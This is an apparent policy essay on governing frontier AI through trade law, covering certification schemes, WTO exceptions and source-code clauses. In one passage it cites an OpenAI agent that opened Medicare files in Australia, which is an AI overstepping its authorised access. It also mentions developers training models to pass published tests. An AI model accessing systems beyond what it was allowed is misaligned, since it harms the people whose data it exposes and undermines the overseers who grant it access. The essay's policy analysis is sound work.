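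To keep such references current, Kushe and Mugdha propose a permanent Committee on AI and Digital Trust within each agreement, with power to update technical annexes, interpret the agreement and carry out joint audits. Definitions would be reviewed on a schedule, and each "shall endeavour" clause would have a timetable for becoming binding. Governments could then raise a testing requirement without renegotiating the whole agreement. The proposal does not specify how the committee would vote. A consensus rule would let one government block an update, while under majority voting governments might have to accept duties they had opposed, and some would probably refuse to join on those terms.

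### Intellectual property as a precedent

The SPS and TBT agreements do not oblige governments to regulate, but supporters can reply that TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, does. It requires members to protect patents, copyright and trademarks to at least a stated level. Patents, for example, must last at least 20 years from filing. A government that offered ten years would be in breach even if it treated foreign and domestic inventors alike, and another government could bring a WTO dispute against it. Labour and environmental chapters in later trade agreements have imposed minimum duties too.

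TRIPS also supports Meltzer's idea that trade agreements should take their content from elsewhere. Because it draws on standards from earlier intellectual property treaties, as he notes, its negotiators did not have to define copyright from scratch.

The precedent settles the legal question but is less encouraging about the politics. Companies with valuable patents and copyrights stood to gain from stronger protection abroad, so their governments had a commercial reason to demand it and to pursue breaches. The benefits of a safety test are spread across the public in every country, including countries that contribute nothing. Safety duties may still attract some commercial support, because developers that already pay for careful testing would want their rivals to pay for it too.

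Bargaining power is a harder problem. Under TRIPS, countries with large intellectual property industries obtained commitments from countries that wanted access to their markets. A safety duty would fall most heavily on the United States and China, which have the leading developers and are among the hardest to pressure through trade. AI safety standards are also much newer than the standards TRIPS built on. The main international treaties on patents and copyright date from the 1880s, whereas the safety institutes finished their first joint guidance in 2026.

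### A draft article

A minimum duty for frontier AI could be quite short. An illustrative version might read:

> Each Party shall require every developer in its territory to have an independent evaluator test any frontier model for the dangerous capabilities listed in Annex A before releasing it. Each Party shall notify the other Parties of any serious incident involving a frontier model within 72 hours of learning of the incident.

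The draft is much firmer than an AI clause such as DEPA's, under which governments only "endeavour to promote" the adoption of governance frameworks. It is also narrower than Kushe and Mugdha's incident proposal, which has no stated deadline and would cover safety incidents, systemic model failures and algorithmic risks that may cross borders. Almost every important word in the draft needs a definition.

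| Words in the draft | What the definition must settle |
|---|---|
| "shall require" | Whether passing a law is enough, or the government must also enforce it |
| "developer in its territory" | Whether the head office, the training site or the place of release decides which government is responsible |
| "frontier model" | A computing threshold, a capability threshold or a list of models, and whether modified versions count |
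| "independent evaluator" | Who qualifies, who pays and how much access the evaluator gets |
| "test" | Which methods to use and how hard to try to draw out hidden capabilities |
| "dangerous capabilities" | Which tasks count and how well the model must perform them |
| "releasing" | Whether use inside the company or by a few selected customers counts |
| "notify" | Who receives the notice, what it must contain and who else may see it |
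| "serious incident" | What kinds of harm count, how much, and whether near misses do |
| "within 72 hours of learning of it" | Whether the clock starts when the company learns of the incident or when the government does |

Some of these choices would decide whether the article worked. If "frontier model" means a model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, negotiators have to pick a figure from proposals that differ by a factor of ten thousand. They also have to account for changes after release. Kerry and colleagues point out that outside companies can extend a model's capabilities by training it further on their own data, so a model that passed its test might become dangerous later. The definition could require a new test after substantial further training, but negotiators would then need to set a threshold for "substantial".

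It is natural for a trade agreement to tie safety duties to "releasing" a product, because trade begins when the product reaches customers. But that may be too late for safety. In October 2026, AISI warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development. An AI agent that a company uses only for its own research could cause harm without being released. Adding "or using it internally" would close this gap, but the treaty would then cover laboratory work that governments may regard as a matter of national security.

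The list of dangerous capabilities has to be precise enough for evaluators to apply and for governments to tell whether a developer has complied. "Help with biological weapons" is too vague, since a biology textbook gives some help. A usable annex might specify a set of tasks and the score at which a model counts as dangerous. But publishing the tasks could help people misuse models or let developers train models to pass. Canada's AI safety institute recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive material such as biological or cyber test data, according to a summary by AISI. The public annex could therefore name the capabilities and leave the tests to a confidential document.

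The OpenAI agent that opened Medicare files in Australia is a useful test case for defining "serious incident". A definition limited to deaths or major economic damage would exclude that incident. One that included any unauthorised access by an AI agent would cover it, but might also produce so many notices that officials overlooked the important ones. A compromise would be to include unauthorised access to government systems or critical infrastructure, whatever the damage.

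The deadline has a loophole because a government may not know about an incident until the company reports it. A company that waited a month would delay the notice by a month without putting the government in breach. Negotiators could fix this by splitting the time. The government would require developers to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, and would then have 48 hours to inform its partners.

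Kushe and Mugdha's committee could revise annexes containing the definitions that are likely to become outdated quickly: the computing threshold, the list of capabilities and the test methods. The deadline and the basic duty to notify could stay in the main text, where governments would find them harder to weaken.

Even with every term defined, the draft requires only a test, so a developer could discover that its model gave expert help with a biological weapon, file the result and release the model without putting its government in breach. To prevent that, the draft would need a third sentence requiring governments to block release until the developer had reduced the danger to an agreed level. That would commit governments to agreed restraint, which is far more demanding than testing and notification.

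## The case for enforcing safety standards through market access

Under this approach, a specialist body would set the safety standards, and governments would use trade measures only to enforce them, by closing their markets to AI from countries that fall short. Trade negotiators would not have to define a frontier model or a dangerous capability, which they are poorly placed to do.

When a safety duty is part of a trade agreement, the government that wants it enforced must bring a case and may wait more than two years for a remedy. Under a market access scheme, that government first bans imports that don't meet the standard, and the excluded country has to bring the case. The ban normally stays in place during the dispute.

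### How certification would work

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, set out a detailed version of this approach. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, not companies. It would work as follows:

1. A group of governments founds the IAIO, which develops minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
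2. Each government regulates its own developers. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence: for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not provide computing power to an unlicensed developer.
3. The IAIO checks whether each country has adopted the standards and can enforce them. A country without a capable regulator may ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.
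4. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. This covers AI products and also ordinary goods that a company developed with uncertified AI.
5. Certified countries may also withhold AI models and inputs, above all specialised chips, from uncertified ones.
6. In the strongest version, a country must write both trade bans into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

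The last step deals with a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing another country is costly, so each government would prefer to leave it to the others. Under the IAIO's strong version, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would put its own certificate at risk. Harack (2024) notes in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* that governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcement. However, Trager and colleagues admit that if one important market left, others might follow and the strong version could collapse.

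National regulators would inspect the developers, so the IAIO's staff would see fewer trade secrets. This might make the scheme more acceptable to countries with frontier developers, but it would make the IAIO dependent on those regulators. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of relying on governments' own accounts. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that went undetected under the convention until defectors exposed it. The IAIO would at least audit each country's system, which the convention has no means of doing.

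The design comes from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees aviation safety. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the agency's standards. Trager and colleagues point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement, so the figures do not show how much the threat of exclusion contributed.

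A 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, found that the treaties that worked were mainly about trade and finance. Trager and colleagues also cite it as evidence that treaties with a trade component work better, which stretches the finding, because the successful treaties were not safety treaties with trade penalties. The review did find that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to make other kinds of treaty more effective.

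### Later versions and doubts

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a summit. In September 2026, the national leaders who called for mandatory testing of frontier AI still described an oversight body only as a possibility.

The scheme may not need full consensus to begin. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start it and that their trade policies would draw others in. Harack adds that it would not require a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think new AI institutions are infeasible in the near future, partly because treaties take so long to negotiate and ratify. Harack's point responds to that concern, but not to their other reasons, which are geopolitical competition and the different policies of the United States, China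 and the EU. Ho and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the IAIO proposal, treat how to get countries to participate as an unresolved question.

Some later proposals combine trade penalties with much stricter aims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would restrict even research that contributes to frontier AI. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would deny non-members any AI chips whose unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, governments could impose sanctions and asset restrictions on a country that tried to build superintelligence. They could also carry out narrow cyber or military operations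 if other methods failed, so the drafters evidently do not expect lost trade to stop every determined government.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known precedent for using trade bans to draw countries into a treaty. Article 4 required members to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. An amendment agreed in 1990 banned exports to non-members from 1993. Another ban covered imports of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members could exempt a non-member from the bans if they determined that it was meeting the treaty's requirements.

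In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives these measures much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership. Without them, a country could have stayed out, attracted the factories that members were closing and sold the chemicals back to members. The bans also made staying out more costly as membership grew, because a non-member had fewer countries to trade with. The threat was credible because carrying it out benefited members by keeping production from moving abroad. Every country eventually joined.

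The bans did not achieve this alone. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay developing countries' costs, and Barrett considers such payments important too. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more weight on the expert panels that worked with industry to identify substitutes.

The United States, the largest producer, also needed little persuading. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country acted. The trade bans therefore had to bring in countries that mattered less to the problem. With frontier AI, a market ban would have to persuade the countries that matter most, the United States and China.

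### Climate clubs

William Nordhaus applied a similar idea to climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members, so customs officials would not need to measure how much carbon was emitted in making each product.

Nordhaus modelled 15 regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. With no tariff, he found no stable club that cut emissions substantially. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in most or all regions. At $100, far fewer regions joined, even with the highest tariffs, because staying out saved so much money.

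These model results depend on a favourable assumption about retaliation. Nordhaus expected governments to change trade law to permit the tariffs and to forbid non-members from responding with their own, which no AI club could count on. The central finding is still useful. A small penalty can secure wide participation when compliance is cheap, but it becomes less effective as compliance costs rise.

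### When a penalty is large enough

To see how this could apply to AI, suppose a country exports $200 billion a year to members of an AI safety club (all figures here are invented). Staying out of the club would cost it 5 per cent of the value of those exports in trade penalties, or $10 billion a year. Complying with the club's testing and licensing rules would cost $3 billion a year. The table compares three situations over five years, without discounting.

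| Five-year total | No strategic gain | Large strategic gain | Large gain, but chips withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost avoided by staying out | $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Expected strategic gain from staying out | $0 | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| Loss on exports from staying out | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Net effect of staying out | −$35 billion | +$165 billion | −$15 billion |
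| Choice | Join | Stay out | Join |

The country with no strategic ambitions joins because the penalty is more than three times the cost of compliance. The government in the middle column believes unrestricted development gives it a 10 per cent chance of a military and economic lead worth $2 trillion. It would join only if the penalty exceeded $43 billion a year, or more than a fifth of the value of its exports to the club. With the penalty unchanged, it would stay out if it put the chance of that lead above 1.75 per cent.

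The last column suggests that withholding chips could matter more than refusing imports. If a shortage of chips cuts the chance of success from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the same $50 billion penalty is enough. But this works only against a country that cannot make or smuggle the chips it needs, and perhaps not for long. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 100 in four years. The exporting countries would also have to keep their list of controlled inputs up to date. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group for arms and dual-use technology, decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the group's lists.

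Governments could weigh the gains from racing and the losses from exclusion differently. A government that feared losing control of its own models might see no strategic gain in racing, and would then join even if the penalty for staying out were small or zero. Another might expect advanced AI to make it less dependent on trade. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as uncertain whether countries with and without advanced AI would continue to gain from trading with each other. If they did not, exclusion from trade would no longer be a threat.

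Iran has had to weigh trade against its nuclear programme. Wasil and colleagues recount that, after years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept complying at first, but complied less as the sanctions intensified. Economic pressure may therefore have helped to secure the limits, but Iran had little reason to keep to them once it lost the promised benefits. An AI club would likewise need to convince countries that joining would keep markets open to them.

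### Whether a ban would be lawful

Trager and colleagues argue that the trade measures they propose would, on their face, comply with WTO law under both the general exceptions and the security exception. US-Shrimp, a WTO dispute about a ban that depended on other countries' rules, is the closest guide to how the general exceptions would apply.

The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. To be certified, a country whose boats caught shrimp where turtles lived generally had to require turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. In 1998, the WTO's appeal body found that the ban's aim fell within an exception for conserving natural resources, and that a government could in principle make imports depend on the exporting country's policies.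 But it ruled against the United States because of how the country had applied the ban.

| What the appeal body criticised | What an AI club would need to do |
|---|---|
| The United States required essentially its own programme everywhere | Accept different rules that are comparably effective |
| It negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others | Make a serious offer of talks to every affected country |
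| It gave some countries three years to adjust and others four months | Give countries comparable time and help |
| It gave rejected countries no hearing, written reasons or appeal | Provide all three |
| It refused shrimp caught with the approved device if the country was uncertified | Consider a route for careful developers in uncertified countries |

The United States revised its procedures and tried to negotiate an agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the ban again, and in 2001 the appeal body upheld the revised version. The United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement before applying the ban.

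The IAIO could meet most of these conditions. Trager and colleagues propose letting governments choose how to implement the standards and offering help to countries with weak regulators. The condition in the last row of the table is harder to meet because the IAIO would certify countries, not companies. A developer with excellent safety practices would lose its export markets if its government had no adequate law. Letting that developer in would make the ban easier to defend, but would reduce the pressure on its government to regulate other developers.

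An AI ban would also face a stricter test than the shrimp ban did. The conservation exception covers measures "relating to" conservation, whereas a measure to protect human life must be "necessary". Trager and colleagues list four considerations: the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They think a ban based on agreed standards would probably pass if it was effective. Preventing mass harm is clearly important enough. The defending government might find it harder to show that the ban contributed much to that aim if people could still download the excluded models. The complaining government could also propose testing each model as a less restrictive alternative.

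A ban on untested AI models would be easier to justify than a ban on products designed with them, such as chairs. Trager and colleagues say that the exceptions can "arguably" cover how a company makes a product as well as the product itself. US-Shrimp partly supports them, since the way shrimp are caught doesn't change the product. But the appeal body noted that the turtles migrated through American waters, which gave the United States a direct interest. An AI club would have to show a comparable link between the foreign model and danger to its own people.

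### Downloads, laboratories and large markets

Even a lawful ban might be hard to enforce. Trager and colleagues concede that governments find software harder to control than physical products. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and people can use a model on foreign computers without importing anything. Trager and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

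Supporters can reply that a ban can hurt a developer's income without stopping every user. Banks, hospitals and manufacturers sign contracts and undergo audits, so most would avoid an illegal model. This is a good answer for developers that sell access to large customers, but a weak one for developers that give their weights away. It also does not deal with criminals, who would use a model whether or not it was certified. Preventing catastrophic misuse would depend on the standards themselves, which could, for example, require developers to prevent unauthorised copying of dangerous models. Those standards would bind only developers in countries that had joined the agreement.

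Tracing AI through supply chains would be harder still. Trager and colleagues mention audits like those for sustainable timber, which follow wood from the forest to the shop. In 1993, members of the Montreal Protocol decided that it was not feasible to ban products made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them. An AI club would probably have to limit its ban to AI services and products that run AI.

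Danger can also arise in training or internal use, before a company has anything to sell. Certification handles this better than a test at the border would, because the IAIO would examine how a country regulates training and data centres. A government could lose its certificate for allowing unlicensed training even if the developer never released the model. The trade ban is only the penalty, and it can fall on exports unrelated to that model.

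However, the club would first have to discover the violation. MIRI's draft lists covert state-backed projects within member countries among the main threats to an agreement, along with countries that stay outside it. The IAIO would exclude military and intelligence systems, which Trager and colleagues expect to need separate treatment. Domestic laws commonly exclude them too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exemptions for defence and national security across its sample, and left those fields out of its analysis partly because governments often do not publish the rules. A country could therefore keep its certificate while its armed forces developed a dangerous model under rules the IAIO had not seen.

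The size of the excluded country's economy is a more basic problem. A small exporter might lose most of its customers, but developers in the United States or China could still sell to a large home market. Those governments could also retaliate, or press club members one at a time to drop the ban. Members would also hurt themselves by enforcing the ban, since their companies would lose access to some of the best models. Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, gained from carrying out their threat.

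The scheme would be much stronger if either the United States or China joined, because the club would then have a very large market and a supply of frontier models. Adding benefits to the penalties might do less to win over the other than the ozone fund did to win over China and India, since both the United States and China can afford their own safety testing. Each would most want evidence that the other was also holding back, which the IAIO could provide only if both let it examine how they regulate their developers.

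## The case that trade rules obstruct AI safety regulation

Writing safety duties into trade agreements and enforcing outside standards through market access are both attempts to use trade law to promote safety, but critics argue that the strength of trade law already works against safety regulation. Negotiators designed trade agreements to remove obstacles to commerce, and a safety test is an obstacle for exporters. The critics add that digital chapters reflect what technology exporters asked for, and that some clauses restrict the access safety regulators need.

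The USMCA's digital trade chapter gives some support to the claim that trade rules obstruct AI safety regulation. The governments that signed it recognise the importance of avoiding "unnecessary barriers" to digital trade and promise to try to encourage self-regulation by industry. The chapter sets minimum duties on privacy, consumer fraud and spam, but none on software safety.

Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand law professor, argued in *Digital Trade Rules and Big Tech* (2020) that digital trade rules surrender public policy to private companies. Susan Aaronson, an American specialist in data governance, argued more narrowly in *Data Is Different* (2018) that rules built for trade fit data badly because much of the data that crosses borders is not part of any sale. The most specific legal argument is about source code.

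### Source-code clauses

A source-code clause forbids governments, with exceptions, from demanding source code, the instructions programmers write for a computer, as a condition of market access. Its stated purpose is to stop forced technology transfer, in which a government makes a foreign company reveal its technology before it may do business, and the secrets may then reach a local competitor. USTR's *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet*, from the office that negotiates American trade agreements, lists protection against forced disclosure of source code and algorithms among the gains over the previous agreement.

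Critics doubt that the clauses serve this purpose. According to Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, the governments that force disclosure have not signed treaties with such clauses. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits*, notes that the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have put them into agreements with one another, although none of the four is known for forcing disclosure. She explains this as an attempt to set a template for later negotiations with other countries. That strategy is reasonable, and supporters of safety duties hope to spread their own clauses the same way, but for now the clauses against forced disclosure bind only the governments that have signed them.

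Secrecy guarantees for source code are still fairly rare. *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code* (Rangel and Wallach, 2024) counted 12 agreements with them among 181 that have digital trade terms. It also points out that the WTO's intellectual property agreement already requires governments to protect confidential business information. CCIA (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, sees other countries' adoption of similar rules as a sign of growing consensus. Twelve agreements are weak evidence of consensus, though they include some of the largest recent ones.

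The clauses differ considerably. The table compares the CPTPP clause, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, with the USMCA clause and a more recent one from an agreement between the UK and Ukraine, which Jones and colleagues quote.

| | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 | UK-Ukraine, Article 132-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clause protects | Source code of mass-market software, except software for critical infrastructure | Source code of any software, and algorithms expressed in that code | Source code, including algorithms embedded in it, but not the same algorithms in any other form |
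| What regulators may still require | Changes to the code so that it complies with the law | Access for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" | Access for an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceedings |
| Who may require access | No regulator under the clause itself | A regulatory body or judicial authority | A regulatory body, a judicial authority or a designated conformity assessment body |

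A conformity assessment body checks whether products meet legal requirements, often before they go on sale. The UK and Ukraine made routine checks much easier to defend by adding these bodies and dropping the word "specific".

Critics disagree about which of the older clauses is worse. The American consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025), prefers the CPTPP clause because it does not limit source-code access to investigations and lets governments order changes to code. Jones and colleagues argue that the clause has no exception for access at all. They are right about the software it covers, but it covers less because it is limited to mass-market software. A model that a developer supplies to a few research laboratories is probably not mass-market software, but a public chatbot might be.

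### A law on access before release

Suppose Canada bans the release of any frontier model until a government evaluator has examined its code and weights. An American developer objects, and the US government brings a case under Article 19.16 of the USMCA.

The ban makes access a condition for distributing software owned by a company from another USMCA country, so the clause applies to at least some of what the law requires. It would not apply if Canada were buying the model for its own use, because the digital chapter excludes government procurement. The clause also doesn't protect companies from their own governments, so the United States could impose the same law on American developers without breaching the USMCA, though the clause would apply if it imposed the law on Canadian developers too. Since most of the leading developers outside China are American, the clause constrains Canada and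 Mexico far more than the United States.

The program that trains or runs the model is plainly source code. Weights are harder to classify, as a toy model shows. Its source code is a single instruction to multiply the input by *w* and add *b*. Training sets *w* to 0.7 and *b* to 2, and the developer stores those numbers in a separate file. A frontier model has far more numbers and a much longer calculation, but it also consists of a program and a file of weights.

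On a narrow reading, the weights of a frontier model are not source code. In a chapter of CEPR's *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade*, Dorobantu, Ostmann and Hitrova define source code as lines that programmers write to instruct a machine, usually in a human-readable text file. Programmers do not write a model's weights, and people cannot read them as instructions.

On a broad reading, machine learning models count as source code. The USMCA does not define the term, and computer scientists told Jones and colleagues that their field has no settled definition. Some use "code" for models too, because a computer can execute them. Irion argues that source code can include machine-generated code, so a model may qualify even without a human author.

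The developer could also argue that the weights are an algorithm. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Multiplying by 0.7 and adding 2 is such a sequence. But the clause protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the numbers 0.7 and 2 appear nowhere in the toy program. The developer would have to persuade a panel that the program and its weights together express the algorithm. The narrow reading fits the wording better, so Canada could probably demand the weights, though it would need the exception to demand the code as well.

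### Whether a routine check is "specific"

The exception lets a regulatory body require a company to "preserve and make available" its code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Irion takes this to cover only case-by-case enforcement after a product is on the market. On her reading, a law requiring conformity assessments for a whole class of software would breach the clause. So would Canada's law, because it applies to every frontier developer, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Public Citizen draws a similar conclusion and adds that a regulator may be unable to justify an investigation until it has seen the code.

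The wording also allows a more permissive reading. Inspections and examinations are often routine, and a health inspector can visit a restaurant without suspecting a violation. If the exception covered only suspected breaches, "investigation" and "enforcement action" would have been enough. The clause does not mention harm or suspicion, or require the software to be on sale already. An evaluator who examines one named model is arguably conducting a specific examination, even if every other model is examined too. In *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements*, Sanchez-Graells calls Irion's conclusion "debatable" and thinks the exception for regulatory examination may be less limiting.

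A strict reader could respond that the permissive reading makes "specific" redundant, because every examination concerns something in particular. Panels try to give each word of a treaty some effect, but that principle also supports reading "inspection" and "examination" as covering more than suspected breaches. The outcome might therefore depend on how Canada drafted its law. A requirement to deposit all code in a government archive would look general. Canada would have a better case if the evaluator opened a separate examination of each model, asked for the code in writing and inspected it on the developer's premises.

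The USMCA exception provides for disclosure only to a "regulatory body", a term the digital chapter does not define. An institute that tests models but cannot order a company to do anything might not qualify. A government that relied on private auditors would need to make them part of the regulator's examination, and another party to the agreement could still object. The draft safety article considered earlier, under which an "independent evaluator" tests each model, could have the same problem if the tests required source code. An agreement with both clauses would have to state which one prevailed.

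If the exception failed, Canada could still invoke the general exceptions or the security exception, which Irion considers less demanding. The security exception might be a stronger defence for a law against biological or cyber attacks than for the consumer and employment rules that most critics worry about. There have been no AI cases, so a regulator would have to risk a dispute to find out whether these defences work.

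### How much access evaluators need

The dispute matters less if evaluators can do their work without code. Jones and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions to a model and studies the answers.
- With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine its weights and internal calculations.
- With outside-the-box access, the evaluator sees how the developer built and tested the model, including code, training data and internal test results.

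They report that more access allows a more thorough assessment, but that experts disagree about how much is necessary. External auditors typically have only black-box access, and a poor audit can give the public false confidence. Dorobantu and colleagues add that code alone explains little about a machine learning system. Evaluators also benefit from knowing the reasoning behind its design, such as what the developer trained it to predict and from what information.

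Many tests for catastrophic risk consist of asking a model to perform dangerous tasks, which requires only black-box access. Irion thinks even this could be in doubt, because the interfaces outsiders use to query a system are written in source code, and she warned in an earlier study that the clauses would protect them. This seems a weaker argument than her reading of "specific", because an evaluator can use an interface without seeing the code behind it, just as a customer does. A government that required developers to build a standard interface and reveal its workings would face more difficulty under the clauses. Jones and colleagues recommend that agreements expressly exclude interfaces, which would remove the doubt with little burden on developers.

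The stronger criticism is that trade rules may let regulators demand source code only after an accident. Dorobantu and colleagues describe the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, partly because of errors in its source code. Under the USMCA, investigators could clearly demand the code after such an accident. Whether they could demand it as a routine condition of sale depends on how "specific" is interpreted. Access after an accident helps prevent a second one, but it would be of little use if the first caused mass harm.

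### Whether the clauses have changed regulation

Industry groups consider the exceptions adequate. CCIA calls the USMCA's digital rules "sufficiently flexible" for governments to change their laws as markets evolve. In *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA*, the software industry association BSA presents the digital trade chapter, including its ban on forced transfers of source code, as a cornerstone of American economic and national security strategy. In *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), the Washington think tank ITIF counts the source-code clause among the agreement's most important commitments. These statements show that the industry values the clause, but not whether a check before release would be lawful.

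The best evidence that a clause has affected AI regulation comes from the EU. Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, a trade policy newsletter, relays a report by the news site Euractiv that trade officials asked for narrower source-code provisions in the EU's AI Act to bring it into line with the EU's trade agreement with the UK. Jones and colleagues cite the same reporting as proof that the EU had to reduce its ambitions. Nobody had filed a complaint, so the clause appears to have affected the law by making officials cautious while they drafted it.

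However, the effect was limited. The final Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, when evaluating it. The EU also adopted a duty on large online platforms to give researchers data through technical interfaces, which Irion had predicted would be inconsistent with the clauses. Trade rules can therefore narrow a regulation without preventing it, and the burden is probably heavier for a small regulator with few trade lawyers than for the EU.

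The critics have interests too. Irion's article received a $5,000 grant from an alliance managed by Public Citizen, which campaigns against the clauses. It also draws on a study she wrote for German consumer organisations. Her legal argument does not depend on this funding, but her strict reading helps the campaign most.

Better drafting could solve much of the problem. Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove the clauses and protect developers through rules on trade secrets. Failing that, they would define source code narrowly and allow assessments that others carry out for a regulator. For frontier AI, an exception might read:

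> Nothing in this Article prevents a Party from requiring access to the source code, algorithms or weights of a frontier model for a safety assessment by or on behalf of a public authority, before or after the model's release.

This would allow the Canadian law, and governments could keep the existing safeguards against disclosure. But Rangel and Wallach doubt that negotiators can predict every exception they will need, and amending a trade agreement requires the consent of all its members.

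### Other digital rules

Digital chapters could restrict safety regulators through their rules on data transfers as well as those on source code. Under Article 19.11 of the USMCA, a government may not restrict companies from sending information across borders electronically in the course of business. Model weights are information, whether or not they are source code. If Canada forbade an American-owned laboratory in Toronto to send the weights of an untested model abroad, it would have to show that the restriction was necessary for a legitimate public aim and no greater than that aim required.

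Article 19.12 of the USMCA bars governments from requiring companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business, and it has no exception of its own. A law requiring frontier models to stay in domestic data centres so that inspectors could reach them would probably breach it. Canada could regulate the data centres already on its territory, but it would have to rely on the treaty's general or security exceptions to require developers to use them.

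Jones and colleagues raise a similar concern about cryptography clauses, under which governments agree not to demand proprietary information about encryption. A developer could encrypt parts of an AI system to avoid scrutiny. Jones and colleagues had not examined these clauses in detail, and they note a national security exception, so this is more a reason to review the clauses than an established obstacle.

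### Who shapes the rules

The critics attribute these clauses to technology companies' privileged access to the negotiators. *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade* (Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei, 2024) describes a US agenda to remove measures that large US technology companies considered impediments to their business, including forced transfers of source code. The United States then promoted the resulting agreements as a "gold standard".

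American companies have a formal channel for such requests. Under the Trade Act of 1974, advisory committees comment on trade policy, and members with security clearance can read confidential negotiating texts. In 2014, during negotiations for the agreement that became the CPTPP, the *Washington Post* found that 85 per cent of the 566 committee members represented companies or trade associations. The membership has changed since then, and the figure covers every industry, so it does not show who wrote the source-code clause.

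In Britain, according to Jones and colleagues, industry representatives regularly advised the government through a Trade Advisory Group on Telecoms and Technology, which has since been disbanded by the government. Consumer groups, trade unions and academics had no equivalent. Jones and colleagues propose a permanent group that would include them along with regulators and the country's AI safety institute. The institute would matter most for frontier AI, because trade officials could ask its model testers what access they need before agreeing to limit it.

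Civil society groups have other ways to raise concerns, but usually later. Public Citizen commented on the USMCA five years after it took effect, in a public consultation that was also open to companies. In New Zealand, Māori claimants challenged the CPTPP before the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches of the country's founding treaty with the Māori. The tribunal found that the source-code clause did not adequately address their concerns about bias in algorithms. New Zealand then stopped negotiating such clauses, including in its agreement with the UK, but it remains bound by the CPTPP.

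Industry influence helps to explain why the clauses define the rights of software owners more carefully than the powers of safety evaluators. It does not prove that a clause is harmful, because companies may know about forced disclosure abroad that officials would otherwise miss.

### The US reversal of 2023

In 2019, the United States proposed a clause like the USMCA's in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce. Irion writes that Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine also supported a ban on forced access to source code, while China and some developing countries opposed it.

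In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew American support for the proposal, along with proposals on data flows, the location of servers and equal treatment of digital products. It wanted to keep enough room to regulate AI and other digital technologies. The critics had argued for years that the clauses restricted such regulation, and the United States, which had done the most to spread them, now partly agreed.

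Rangel and Wallach, who campaign for changes to trade policy, welcomed the decision. They compared the source-code proposal to a treaty that would stop health agencies from demanding a medicine's formula and test data before it goes on sale. The comparison is too broad, because the proposal would still have let governments require test results that did not reveal code or algorithms.

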